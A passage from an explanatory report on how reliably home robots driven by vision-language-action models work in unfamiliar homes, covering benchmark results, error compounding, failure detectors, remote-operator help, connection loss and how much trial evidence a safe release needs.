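Some members of the team also built MolmoAct2, which ranked first among the VLAs in every category. On two of the robot types, the other VLAs had learned from MolmoAct2's recordings, which may have helped MolmoAct2. But evaluators did not know which model they were watching. Bias towards MolmoAct2 also could not explain the low scores, because MolmoAct2 itself failed at least 87 percent of the time.

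These results look much worse than those from the three homes, mainly because the tests differ. Physical Intelligence tested its own robots on a few kinds of chores that resembled the training data, and gave credit for partial progress. Nguyen and colleagues let strangers invent the tasks and counted a success only when the robot finished. Their test is closer to what an owner would expect from a general-purpose robot.

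Training a robot on demonstrations recorded where it will work makes a large difference. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, using the same robot in the same place as the test, and retrained the five VLAs on them. π0.5 then succeeded in 77.6 percent of attempts on a cheap single arm, 84.0 percent on a research arm and 93.6 percent on a two-armed robot. These everyday tasks, such as stacking bowls and closing a laptop, may have been easier than the ones evaluators invented, so the retraining may not account for the whole improvement. Recording the demonstrations is also a lot of work, since a household with 50 chores would need 5,000 of them.

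On the Unitree G1 humanoid, however, no VLA completed any of the five tasks even once after this training, and the average share of steps completed ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 percent.

Google DeepMind's own results for a humanoid are better. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the figures from the company's charts:

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
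| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
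| | Sort varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | Pick and place objects | 74.2% |

Humanoid Guide doesn't give the number of attempts. The SharpaWave figures are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 attempts per task. With that many attempts, the differences among the four lowest figures could easily be chance, but the difference between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is too large to be easily explained by chance. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread first, and a small error is enough to spoil the attempt. The figures also don't show how much the test scenes differed from the training scenes, so they are better evidence of what the hands can do than of how well the robot would work in a new kitchen.

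### What is new about a new place

A new home can differ from the training data in its layout (as with the moved basket), objects, lighting, instructions and people. Physical Intelligence tested its robot on unfamiliar objects by asking it to pick up particular items from a kitchen counter. As the training data covered more homes, success improved faster on unseen objects of familiar kinds than on kinds absent from the data. Leaving out the web material hurt performance mainly on the absent kinds, presumably because the web has pictures of many things that no robot has held.

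A VLA can fail on new instructions even when everything else is familiar. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports a test of π0.5 on a real robot. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts when told to put a doll in a basket or an eggplant on a plate. It failed all 20 when the instruction instead described the doll as something a child sleeps with, or the eggplant as an ingredient of ratatouille, and all 20 when the instruction required a comparison, such as choosing the smallest object. Twenty failures in a row could still happen if the true success rate were about 10 percent, but that is far below the 95 percent success rate with the plain instructions. Two other systems completed at least 90 percent of the reworded tasks, so the objects were not the problem.

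Learned robots also struggle with objects they cannot fully see. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five models in simulation, including π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero, and none exceeded a 30 percent success rate on any task. Success fell below 20 percent when the object was partly hidden. No model completed the tasks that require remembering an object after it disappears from view, because the models make little or no use of earlier images. A robot with this limitation might also fail to account for a child who has walked behind a kitchen counter.

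These models have quite different designs, but they tended to fail in the same way on the same tasks. A second VLA run alongside the first to catch its mistakes would therefore probably miss many of them.

The effect of lighting is harder to isolate because a published average can combine several changes. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, all four models scored lower in randomised scenes than in scenes like those in their training. The best-documented drop was for the developers' own model, whose score fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent.

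In most of these tests, an evaluator sets up the scene and then nobody interferes with it. In a home, a toddler might take the cup that the robot is reaching for, put it back upside down and then grab the gripper. This changes both the layout and the task, and puts a person within the robot's reach. The robot would probably succeed less often in that home than it did in the tests.

### Why a small error grows

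VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person operates the robot while a computer records each camera picture with the movement the person made. Training then adjusts the model until it produces similar movements from similar pictures. This works well while the robot stays close to what the person did.

Suppose a robot's model learns to carry a pan from demonstrations in which the pan always stays level, so it doesn't learn how to correct a tilt. If the robot's grip slips and the pan tilts by three degrees, the model's next movement is a little less accurate because the training data contains few pictures of a pan at that angle. The tilt then grows to six degrees, an angle with even fewer pictures in the data.

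Good demonstrators make this worse because they rarely make mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from them. For the last stage of π0.5's training, Physical Intelligence kept only successful recordings below a certain length. This was a sensible way to remove sloppy work, but it probably also removed recordings in which someone made a mistake and then corrected it.

A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a robot has a small chance *e* of slipping at each of *T* actions. If it never gets back on course, a slip spoils every action after it, and a slip is equally likely to come early or late. For small *e*,

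spoiled actions without recovery ≈ *e* × *T*² ÷ 2

If the robot instead gets back on course within *r* actions,

spoiled actions with recovery ≈ *e* × *T* × *r*

A robot that takes 20 actions a second takes 1,000 actions in a 50-second task. If it makes one mistake per 10,000 actions and cannot recover, it spoils about 50 actions per task on average. If it can recover within a second, it spoils about two. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of spoiled actions for the robot that cannot recover, but only doubles it for the robot that can.

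Executing movements in long chunks can both reduce and increase drift. The robot makes fewer separate decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, but it cannot correct a slip until it looks again. In *CLIFT* (2026), a method for adapting Google's on-board model to a G1 humanoid, the robot executes 1.6 seconds of movement before it plans again. If a pan starts to tip early in that time, it could be empty before the robot can respond.

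### Learning from corrections and from trial and error

The direct remedy is to collect data from the situations the robot's own mistakes create. The robot works by itself while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The recording then includes both the mistake, such as a tilted pan, and the movement that corrects it.

Physical Intelligence combined this with trial and error in *π∗0.6* (2025). Besides the corrections, the company uses recordings of the robot working alone, including its failures. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these labels to estimate, at any moment, how many steps remain before the task is finished. The program can then judge a movement by comparing two estimates:

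benefit = steps left before − steps taken − steps left afterwards

Suppose the network estimates that a robot making espresso has 3,000 steps left. If the estimate is 2,900 after 50 steps, the robot has saved 50 steps, so the benefit is 50. If a cup slips during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 3,400 instead, the benefit is −450. The program uses this number to label movements as good or bad, except that it labels all human corrections as good. It then trains the VLA on both kinds of movement with their labels. At work, the robot always runs the VLA with the "good" label. The VLA can therefore learn from its bad movements without copying them.

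This training roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled the number of these tasks the robot completed in an hour. The final success rate was around 90 percent or higher on every task except the varied laundry. The robots improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without any human corrections, using 300 attempts in each of two rounds.

Learning this way takes a lot of robot time. Each round of box folding took 960 attempts, 360 of them with a person ready to step in. At up to ten minutes per attempt, a round could take up to 160 hours. People usually adjust after one or two mistakes, as Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind notes in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

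The company also measured the gains on tasks the robot had practised, with two arms fixed in place. A robot that has learned to recover from a slipping cup at one espresso machine may not recover at another. Robots learn from corrections to errors that have already happened somewhere, so it makes sense to collect corrections from many homes. A robot that runs its model on board can still contribute if its owner agrees to share the recordings.

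### Twenty steps in a row

Even a reliable skill becomes unreliable when a task needs it many times. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed step ruins the task, then *n* steps succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*. Clearing a table might take 20 steps, and at 99 percent each, the robot finishes 82 percent of the time:

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
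|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 74.2% | 22% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |

The last row uses Gemini Robotics 2's result for picking and placing with grippers. At that rate, a robot moving five objects would succeed with all five less than a quarter of the time. To finish a 20-step task 99 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95 percent of the time.

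The calculation underestimates the success rate of a robot that can try again. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more attempt, its success rate on each step rises from 99 to 99.99 percent, and it completes all 20 steps 99.8 percent of the time. A robot can try again after dropping a towel, but not after dropping a glass. If it cannot work an unfamiliar handle, a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason.

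This is also why scores for progress and success can differ so much. DreamZero completed 4.85 percent of *X2Real*'s tasks in familiar scenes, but its progress score was about 34 out of 100. A half-cleared table may still be useful to the owner, but a half-finished attempt to move a pan off a lit hob can be worse than no attempt.

### Failed tasks and harmful ones

A robot's success rate does not measure how dangerous it is. If a robot is asked for a cup, standing still and dropping the cup on somebody's foot count equally as failures. A robot can also do damage while completing its task. In Park and colleagues' simulations with stationary obstacles, π0.5 without a safety filter hit something in about seven in ten of its successful attempts.

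Someone who wants to know the risk has to multiply several numbers:

harmful events per day = tasks per day × (share that fail × share of failures that do harm + share that succeed × share of successes that do harm)

A robot can do better than another on a benchmark that counts successes and still injure people more often. Suppose two robots each do 50 tasks a day and never do harm when they succeed. The first fails 10 percent of the time, mostly by giving up, and one failure in 1,000 hurts somebody, so it causes one injury every 200 days. The second fails only 1 percent of the time, but it moves fast and never gives up, and one failure in 50 hurts somebody, so it causes one injury every 100 days.

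Nguyen and colleagues let evaluators stop an attempt that risked damaging the robot or the objects around it. The evaluators ended one VLA's trials with a drawer after a single attempt and GR00T N1.7's trials with a microwave after nine. These stops are useful warnings, but a stopped attempt counts the same in the success rates as one in which the robot ran out of time.

The training method in *π∗0.6* also doesn't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. Every failed attempt incurs the same penalty, whether the robot was too slow or spilled the coffee, and every extra step adds a small penalty, so training favours speed. A maker could instead give harmful failures a larger penalty. Physical Intelligence has shown that the method can remove a particular fault, folding shirts with the collar facing down. To remove a dangerous behaviour in the same way, the company would need recordings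 of it, preferably from a laboratory.

In the 2025 tests in three homes, π0.5 controlled the robots' arms and base without separate collision detection. The paper's scores measure how much tidying the robots did, not how such a robot would behave if a child joined in the tidying.

### Whether a smaller model copes worse

The case for running the VLA on the robot would be much weaker if only large models could handle unfamiliar homes. Google DeepMind published the most direct comparison of large and on-board models in Parada's 2025 announcement, which charts success on nine tasks after changes to how the scene looks, what the instruction means, or what movement is required. Google's flagship model succeeded in about 60 to 75 percent of attempts, depending on the kind of change, and the on-board version in about 52 to 74 percent. The best earlier on-board model succeeded in 11 to 36 percent.

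Google's on-board model did somewhat worse than its flagship, but it beat a rival's on-board model by a much wider margin. Google still advised developers to use the flagship for the hardest unfamiliar tasks and for complicated instructions.

The 2026 models cannot be compared in this way, because Google's charts compare On-Device 2 only with its predecessor. Google DeepMind says On-Device 2 is competitive with larger models on tasks like those in its training, but does not claim this for unfamiliar tasks. This suggests that the gap is wider on unfamiliar tasks, though how much wider is unclear. On-Device 2 is also built on Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology, so a comparison with Gemini Robotics 2 would reflect a difference of one generation as well as the difference in size.

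Training data has a clearer effect. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the model and the number of distinct training examples the same. Performance in mock homes that were not in the data generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. Varied locations were not enough on their own, because a version trained without data from other robots and the web did much worse.

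GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 are broadly similar in size, but moving the basket lowered one model's score by about 45 points and the other's by about 4. More practice data raised On-Device 2's success on two unfamiliar robots by 47 and 51 percentage points. Both gains are far larger than the difference between Google's on-board and flagship models in 2025.

The best evidence that model size helps comes from the general-purpose models in *RoboColosseum*, which run in data centres. In 901 comparisons with VLAs on the same task, they made more progress in 394, less in 265, and tied in the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the VLAs by an average of 12.1 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0. Broad knowledge apparently helps with a task that nobody has demonstrated. But Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind the VLAs, and none of the three models finished tasks reliably.

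Many of the VLAs with these high failure rates already fit on a robot. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both run on a Jetson Thor, so moving either of them from a server to the robot does not make it fail more often in unfamiliar places, provided that compression does not change its behaviour. The maker does give up the option of using a much larger model, but there is little evidence so far that a larger VLA would do much better in these places. A developer could check by training the same VLA at several sizes on the same recordings and testing every version in the same unfamiliar homes.

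## Whether a robot can detect its own failure and get help in time

A robot that often fails in unfamiliar homes might still be acceptable if it detected each failure early enough to prevent harm. It may have less than a second to tighten its grip on a slipping pan, but half a minute to put back the wrong bottle before the contents reach somebody's food. A failure detector is a program that monitors the robot's model as it runs and warns when the task is going wrong. Current detectors catch many failures in laboratory tests, but they do worse on unfamiliar tasks, where a home robot would need them most.

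### How failure detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how far the robot's situation is from its training data. A VLA turns each camera picture into lists of numbers, and the detector compares these with the lists from earlier successful runs. A large difference means the scene is unfamiliar, but the robot may still succeed. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in simulation with changes such as different lighting, layout, wording or camera angle. It succeeded 751 times, so a robot that stopped at anything unfamiliar would have abandoned more than half of these runs unnecessarily.

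*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports an extreme case of false alarms. A robot had to close a box of unfamiliar size, and a failure detector built on the robot's own image encoder raised an alarm in every run, although the robot succeeded in 41 percent of them.

Other detectors measure disagreement between the VLA's predictions. They sample several action chunks for the same picture, or compare the overlapping parts of two successive chunks. If the movements differ a lot, the model may have no good plan, or there may be two good plans, such as passing a chair on the left or on the right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether the predictions form a few clear groups or scatter widely. Its program raises an alarm only if the predictions scatter and the pictures are unfamiliar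 over a short period. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines distance with disagreement, since a robot can move consistently towards a failure.

A small classifier can instead read the VLA's internal states and compute a failure score from them. *SAFE* (2025) reports that the internal states of failing runs tend to gather in one region, even across different tasks. In one run, the VLA's internal state moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot. The classifier adds less than a millisecond, whereas generating ten predictions with π0 instead of one made it about 1.5 times slower.

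*SAFE* compares detectors by the chance that they give a failed run a higher score than a successful one, which is 50 percent for guessing. On simulated tasks that were new to the detectors, the classifier reached 78 percent, the best distance measure 74 percent, and the best measure of disagreement among ten predictions 71 percent. The classifier leads by a fairly small margin, but it also needs little enough computation to run on a robot.

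The slowest detectors are vision-language models that use video of the robot to assess whether the task is progressing. They may detect a mistake that leaves no trace in the VLA's own states, such as carrying away the wrong cup. Römer and colleagues object that these models react only once the error is visible. Sentinel, a system described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, runs one of these models alongside a check on successive action chunks. The combination caught every failure in one set of tests, but false alarms rose to 13 percent. A simpler model in the same work classified a successful run as a failure because the 30-second time limit had passed.

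### Setting the alarm threshold

All these detectors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it may go before the robot stops. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold so that false alarms stay below a stated rate. Suppose a maker will accept false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs:

1. The maker lets the robot work until it has 99 successful runs.
2. For each run, it records the highest score that the detector gave.
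3. It puts the 99 scores in order and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold.

If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the other 99. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. For *n* successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate α,

threshold = the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

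This works for any detector. Even a program that produced random scores would keep its false alarms to 5 percent, but it would miss about 95 percent of failures. The guarantee covers only successful runs, and it holds on average over many calibrations, so a particular threshold can have a higher false-alarm rate. It also requires enough data, because with 12 successful runs, no threshold can guarantee a rate below 1 in 13, or about 8 percent.

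The bigger problem for a home robot is that the guarantee assumes nothing has changed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that new surroundings, worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot all weaken the guarantee. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions. In a new kitchen, every score may rise a little because everything looks slightly different, pushing runs that are going well over the threshold.

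### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how much worse detectors perform on new tasks. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the internal states of a VLA. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, because a robot that has already dropped a cup looks different from one that is about to. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the time of each mistake from video, so errors in its labels would affect the results.

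The main tests used GR00T N1.7 on 218 simulated tasks. Each of 14 trials held some tasks back from training, but several trials shared the same held-back tasks, so there were only ten different sets. The table gives the averages when Podolinsky and colleagues aimed for at most 20 percent false alarms:

| Way of setting the threshold | Tasks | False alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
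| Conformal prediction | Familiar | 19.2% | 72.9% |
| Conformal prediction | Unfamiliar | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Learn-then-Test | Familiar | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| Learn-then-Test | Unfamiliar | 15.5% | 37.0% |

On unfamiliar tasks, conformal prediction produced nearly twice the intended share of false alarms, and the detector still missed more than a third of the failures or caught them too late. Learn-then-Test is a stricter method that also sets a target for caught failures, here at least 35 percent. It provides no threshold when the calibration data cannot support both targets, which happened in 7 of the 14 trials. This helps a maker find out before release that the detector isn't good enough. But when the method did provide a threshold, the detector caught little more than a third of failures on unfamiliar tasks.

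Tests on a real arm gave worse results. Podolinsky and colleagues scored each detector by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. VLA-TuG scored 47.6 percent on familiar tasks and 25.8 percent on unfamiliar ones. A program that raised the alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20 percent. These results are noisy because each calibration had only 12 to 14 successful runs, but they give little reason to trust such a detector with an unfamiliar task.

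A low failure rate makes false alarms more of a nuisance. In the 218-task data, the robot failed in 58 percent of runs, so most alarms were real. For a home robot,

share of alarms that are real = (failure rate × share caught) ÷ (failure rate × share caught + success rate × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a robot does 50 tasks a day and fails at 5 percent of them, and its detector performs as well as VLA-TuG with conformal prediction did on unfamiliar simulated tasks. The detector would catch about 1.5 of the day's 2.5 failures in time and raise about 18 false alarms. Only one alarm in 12 would be real, and an owner who had to answer them all would probably soon stop paying attention.

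Detectors do better when less has changed. *OGAM* (2026) tests a monitor that checks which object the VLA is attending to. Across four VLAs given reworded instructions, the monitor caught 87 to 100 percent of failures and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 percent of successful runs. Most of the failures it did not catch were physical ones in which the VLA attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

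The timing also limits what these detectors can prevent. The monitor in *OGAM* waits for a warning sign to last three seconds, and the median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a failing run. A stop that late can keep a robot from carrying the wrong bottle across the room, but not from dropping a slipping pan. VLA-TuG can react faster, but Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as timely even if it comes at the moment of the mistake, so their percentages don't show how much time the robot would have to respond.

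### What the robot does after an alarm

*RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a failure detector together with the response it triggers. An accurate alarm is of little use if the robot has already dropped the cup, or if its correction makes things worse. *RESCUE* restores the robot and its model to a saved state and compares what it would take to finish the task from there with different responses.

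Podolinsky and colleagues suggest a promising design in which a fast VLA runs on the robot, and the robot would call a slower language model in the cloud for reasoning only after a local detector raises an alarm. Their detector, VLA-TuG, needs only 0.12 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so its score is ready before the robot carries out the current chunk of actions. In one demonstration, VLA-TuG raised an alarm when a real arm was about to miss a mushroom. The program paused the VLA and moved the gripper towards the mushroom, and the VLA then resumed and picked it up. Podolinsky and colleagues show individual examples of such corrections but have not measured how often the corrections work.

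In *FailSafe* (2025), a vision-language model that corrected the arm's position improved VLAs' performance by up to 22.6 percent but added 3.8 to 9.1 seconds. Most of that time went on replanning in the simulator, so a real system might be faster. A delay of several seconds does no harm when a robot has missed a mushroom, but a tipping pan needs an immediate local response. The vision-language model can only help decide what to do afterwards.

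A robot that detects a failure might immediately stop, retreat or ask for help. Stopping suits a robot that is holding the wrong bottle. Retreating along the path it has just taken is often safer than trying a new one, because that path was clear a moment ago. The robot still has to check that nobody has stepped into it. Asking for help makes sense only if the robot can wait safely for an answer.

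A detector that identified the kind of failure would make this choice easier. VLA-TuG tries to, but on unfamiliar simulated tasks its top prediction was right only about 20 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for always predicting the most common kind. On the real arm, the figures were 22 percent and 20 percent. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the most dangerous of the detector's top three predictions. This is sensible, but the robot would often respond more drastically than it needed to. The robot's load is probably a better guide, since carrying a pan of oil, for example, limits the safe responses whatever has gone wrong.

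A walking robot needs even earlier warning, because it may fall when it stops. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor developed with Siemens that alerts an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely. In that study, a safe stop meant standing with both arms hanging down, which is risky if the robot is holding something. The researchers hope that humanoids will eventually use the monitor themselves to avoid situations where they can't stop safely.

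### Asking a person

1X already offers help from remote operators, people who advise or drive a robot over a network. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, owners of 1X's home robot, NEO, schedule sessions in "Expert Mode" and list the harder chores they want done. Recordings of these sessions help train NEO's model. 1X says on its website, as quoted by The NESS, that NEO works "autonomously by default".

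DroneXL (2025) reports, however, that every task in the Wall Street Journal's 2025 test needed a remote operator, who saw inside the home through the robot's cameras. Even with a person in control, fetching a bottle of water from a fridge a few steps away took one minute and seven seconds, mainly because the robot had trouble opening the door, according to Notebookcheck. The robot tested was a predecessor of the model planned for 2026.

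Scheduled help also serves a different purpose from an alarm. The owner books an expert for a chore the robot is known to be unable to do, such as folding an awkward shirt, so no expert would be waiting if the robot unexpectedly started to drop a pan. A maker could keep operators on call, but they would still need time to open the video, understand the scene and take control. If that took 20 seconds, an operator could help a robot that was stuck at a cupboard, but could not intervene before a child two metres away reached the pan.

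The robot should therefore ask for help as early as possible, ideally before it lifts anything. If it is unsure where to put a hot pan, for example, it can leave the pan on the hob while it waits for an answer. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a reasoning model asks for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

### When many robots ask at once

A whole fleet of robots can need help at once, as Waymo's driverless cars did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing and failed to cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and drivers had to swerve around them.

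Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

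This is Waymo's own account, and it omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of cars that blocked traffic. It is still good evidence that the problem was the number of simultaneous requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow:

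operators busy on average = requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose a company runs 1,000 home robots, each robot asks for help once every ten hours, and an operator needs three minutes per request. Five operators are busy on average, so a team of eight can usually cope. If a faulty update then makes every robot ask within a few minutes, the team faces 3,000 minutes of work, and the last robot waits more than six hours. The company would need 600 operators to clear the requests in five minutes.

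Adding staff is therefore unrealistic. Waymo instead decided to give its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. If such a change let nine out of ten robots in the example proceed alone, the team of eight would clear the rest in under 40 minutes. But the robots would then make more decisions without a human check, so the maker would need evidence that those decisions are safe.

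A company can also sort requests by urgency, so that a robot holding a pan gets help before one that cannot find a sock. It can require robots to wait where they do no harm. For example, a car should ask for help before it enters an intersection, because stopping halfway across would block cross traffic as well as the cars behind it. A home robot should move out of a doorway before it waits for an answer.

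### When the connection fails

A power cut would switch off most owners' home routers. Battery-powered robots would keep working, but many could not contact anybody. A robot that relies on remote help needs to be able to detect a lost connection, reject instructions that arrive too late, and keep itself and its load safe.

Engineers detect a dead connection with a watchdog timer. The operator's computer sends a short message at regular intervals, even when there is no new command, and each message resets a timer on the robot. If the timer runs out, the robot starts its local behaviour. A short limit makes the robot react quickly but causes false alarms. Suppose the computer sends ten messages a second and the network loses 1 percent of them at random. If the robot reacted to every lost message, it would stop about every ten seconds. If it waited for three losses in a row, it would stop about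 once in 28 hours. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so a maker would have to measure the pattern of losses in actual homes.

The timer alone does not protect against old commands. Suppose the connection freezes for two seconds while an operator is moving the pan forward, then delivers all the delayed messages at once. The timer resets when they arrive, and the robot could carry out a movement the operator chose before a child walked in. The robot should therefore reject any command based on a picture older than a fixed limit, such as a quarter of a second.

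To let the robot check how old the operator's view is, the operator's computer can attach the number of the latest picture on the screen to each command. The robot knows when it took that picture, so it can work out the picture's age using its own clock. This age includes the delay in both directions, and the two clocks don't need to be synchronized. When the connection returns after a loss, the robot should send a new picture and wait for the operator to confirm the next movement.

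What the robot does in the meantime should depend on its load and position:

| Situation when the connection fails | Suitable local behaviour |
|---|---|
| Empty hands, clear of people and doorways | Stop and stay still |
| Carrying laundry | Stop, then put it down if the connection stays dead |
| Carrying hot oil | Keep the pan level, slow down gently and put it on a surface already known to be clear |
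| Standing in a doorway | Move slowly to the nearest clear space |
| Supporting someone who is standing up | Hold steady until the person is safely seated or standing alone |

A robot with its VLA on board can put the pan down with the same skills it used to pick it up. If the VLA runs on a server, the robot's on-board fallback has to be able to put the pan down in the owner's kitchen. Before lifting the pan, either robot should check that it can reach a clear, heatproof surface from every point on its route without outside help. If it can't, it should leave the pan where it is.

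## How much evidence a release needs, and what standards and laws ask for

Suppose a maker builds a kitchen robot that slows down near people and can put a pan down without a network connection. Before selling it, the maker runs a long trial in volunteers' homes, and nobody gets hurt. Whether that is enough evidence depends on how rare serious injuries have to be. A trial alone is rarely enough to show the low injury rates that a mass-market product would need.

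### What a clean record proves

If serious injuries happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per hour, then

chance of no injury in *n* hours = e^(−λ*n*)

If the rate were high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually reject any rate at which the chance of that luck is below 5 percent. Solving the equation for 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

highest rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

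To show that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a maker needs 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would take 375 days to reach that total. Ten laboratory robots working ten hours a day would take 82 years.

If somebody does get hurt, the robot may still be safe enough, but the proof takes longer:

| Serious injuries in the trial | Robot-hours needed | Days for 1,000 robots |
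|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 375 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 593 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 787 |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 969 |

The maker has to fix the length of the trial beforehand. If the maker extends the trial after each injury until the figures look good, a dangerous robot gets extra chances to pass.

Many acceptable robots would also fail such a trial. A robot that injures someone once in 2 million hours is twice as safe as the target, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury. At one injury in 10 million hours, the chance is 74 percent. So a maker needs a robot about ten times as safe as the target to have a good chance of passing.

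One serious injury per million hours isn't a strict target. At that rate, a robot working eight hours a day would seriously injure someone once in about 340 years on average, which would seem very safe to a single household. But 10,000 such robots, a year's output at the capacity 1X claims for its factory, would seriously injure about 29 people a year. Proving a rate ten times lower would take the fleet of 1,000 more than ten years.

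Some hours of a trial provide more evidence about a given risk than others. If a child is nearby for a tenth of the trial, 3 million hours without an injury include only 300,000 with a child present, which rules out only rates above ten injuries per million hours with a child present.

### When the model or the home changes

The formula assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If a maker replaces the model every month, a fleet of 1,000 robots logs 240,000 hours with each version, so rates of up to 12.5 injuries per million hours remain plausible. The maker would need 12,500 robots to lower that limit to one per million hours before the next update.

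Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be excessive, but the maker has to explain why each piece it reuses still applies. A new VLA doesn't weaken the motors' force limits, and a change to the robot's voice probably doesn't affect how it carries a pan. But even a change that looks harmless can matter, as when compilation occasionally reversed π0.5's command to the gripper.

Releasing an update to a few robots first is a good way to catch gross faults, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones. In a week, 300 robots work 16,800 hours. If nobody gets hurt in that time, the maker can rule out an injury rate higher than about one in 5,600 hours, but even that rate would be terrible.

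A new kind of home creates a similar problem. Suppose 2 percent of a 3-million-hour trial takes place in homes with toddlers. The overall bound is one injury per million hours, but the bound for those homes, which account for only 60,000 hours, is 50 per million. A maker that advertises only the overall figure would be using safe hours with adults to hide how little evidence it has about children.

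Makers can learn faster from events that happen more often than injuries, such as blows that exceed the force limit without hurting anyone. If these hard contacts happen once in 10,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 would have about 24 in a month, and a maker would probably notice if an update doubled them. But an update can also change how likely a contact is to injure someone. For example, robots running a new model might bump into people half as often but be holding a knife when they do.

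### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars are the best test of how much a large record can prove. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its published differences imply roughly these counts:

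| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

This is strong evidence. Waymo raised the human total for reported injuries because people do not report about a third of such crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer than human drivers. The figure for serious crashes is less exact because it depends on only three events, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

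*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers read the incident reports that companies must file with the US government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below that of human drivers.

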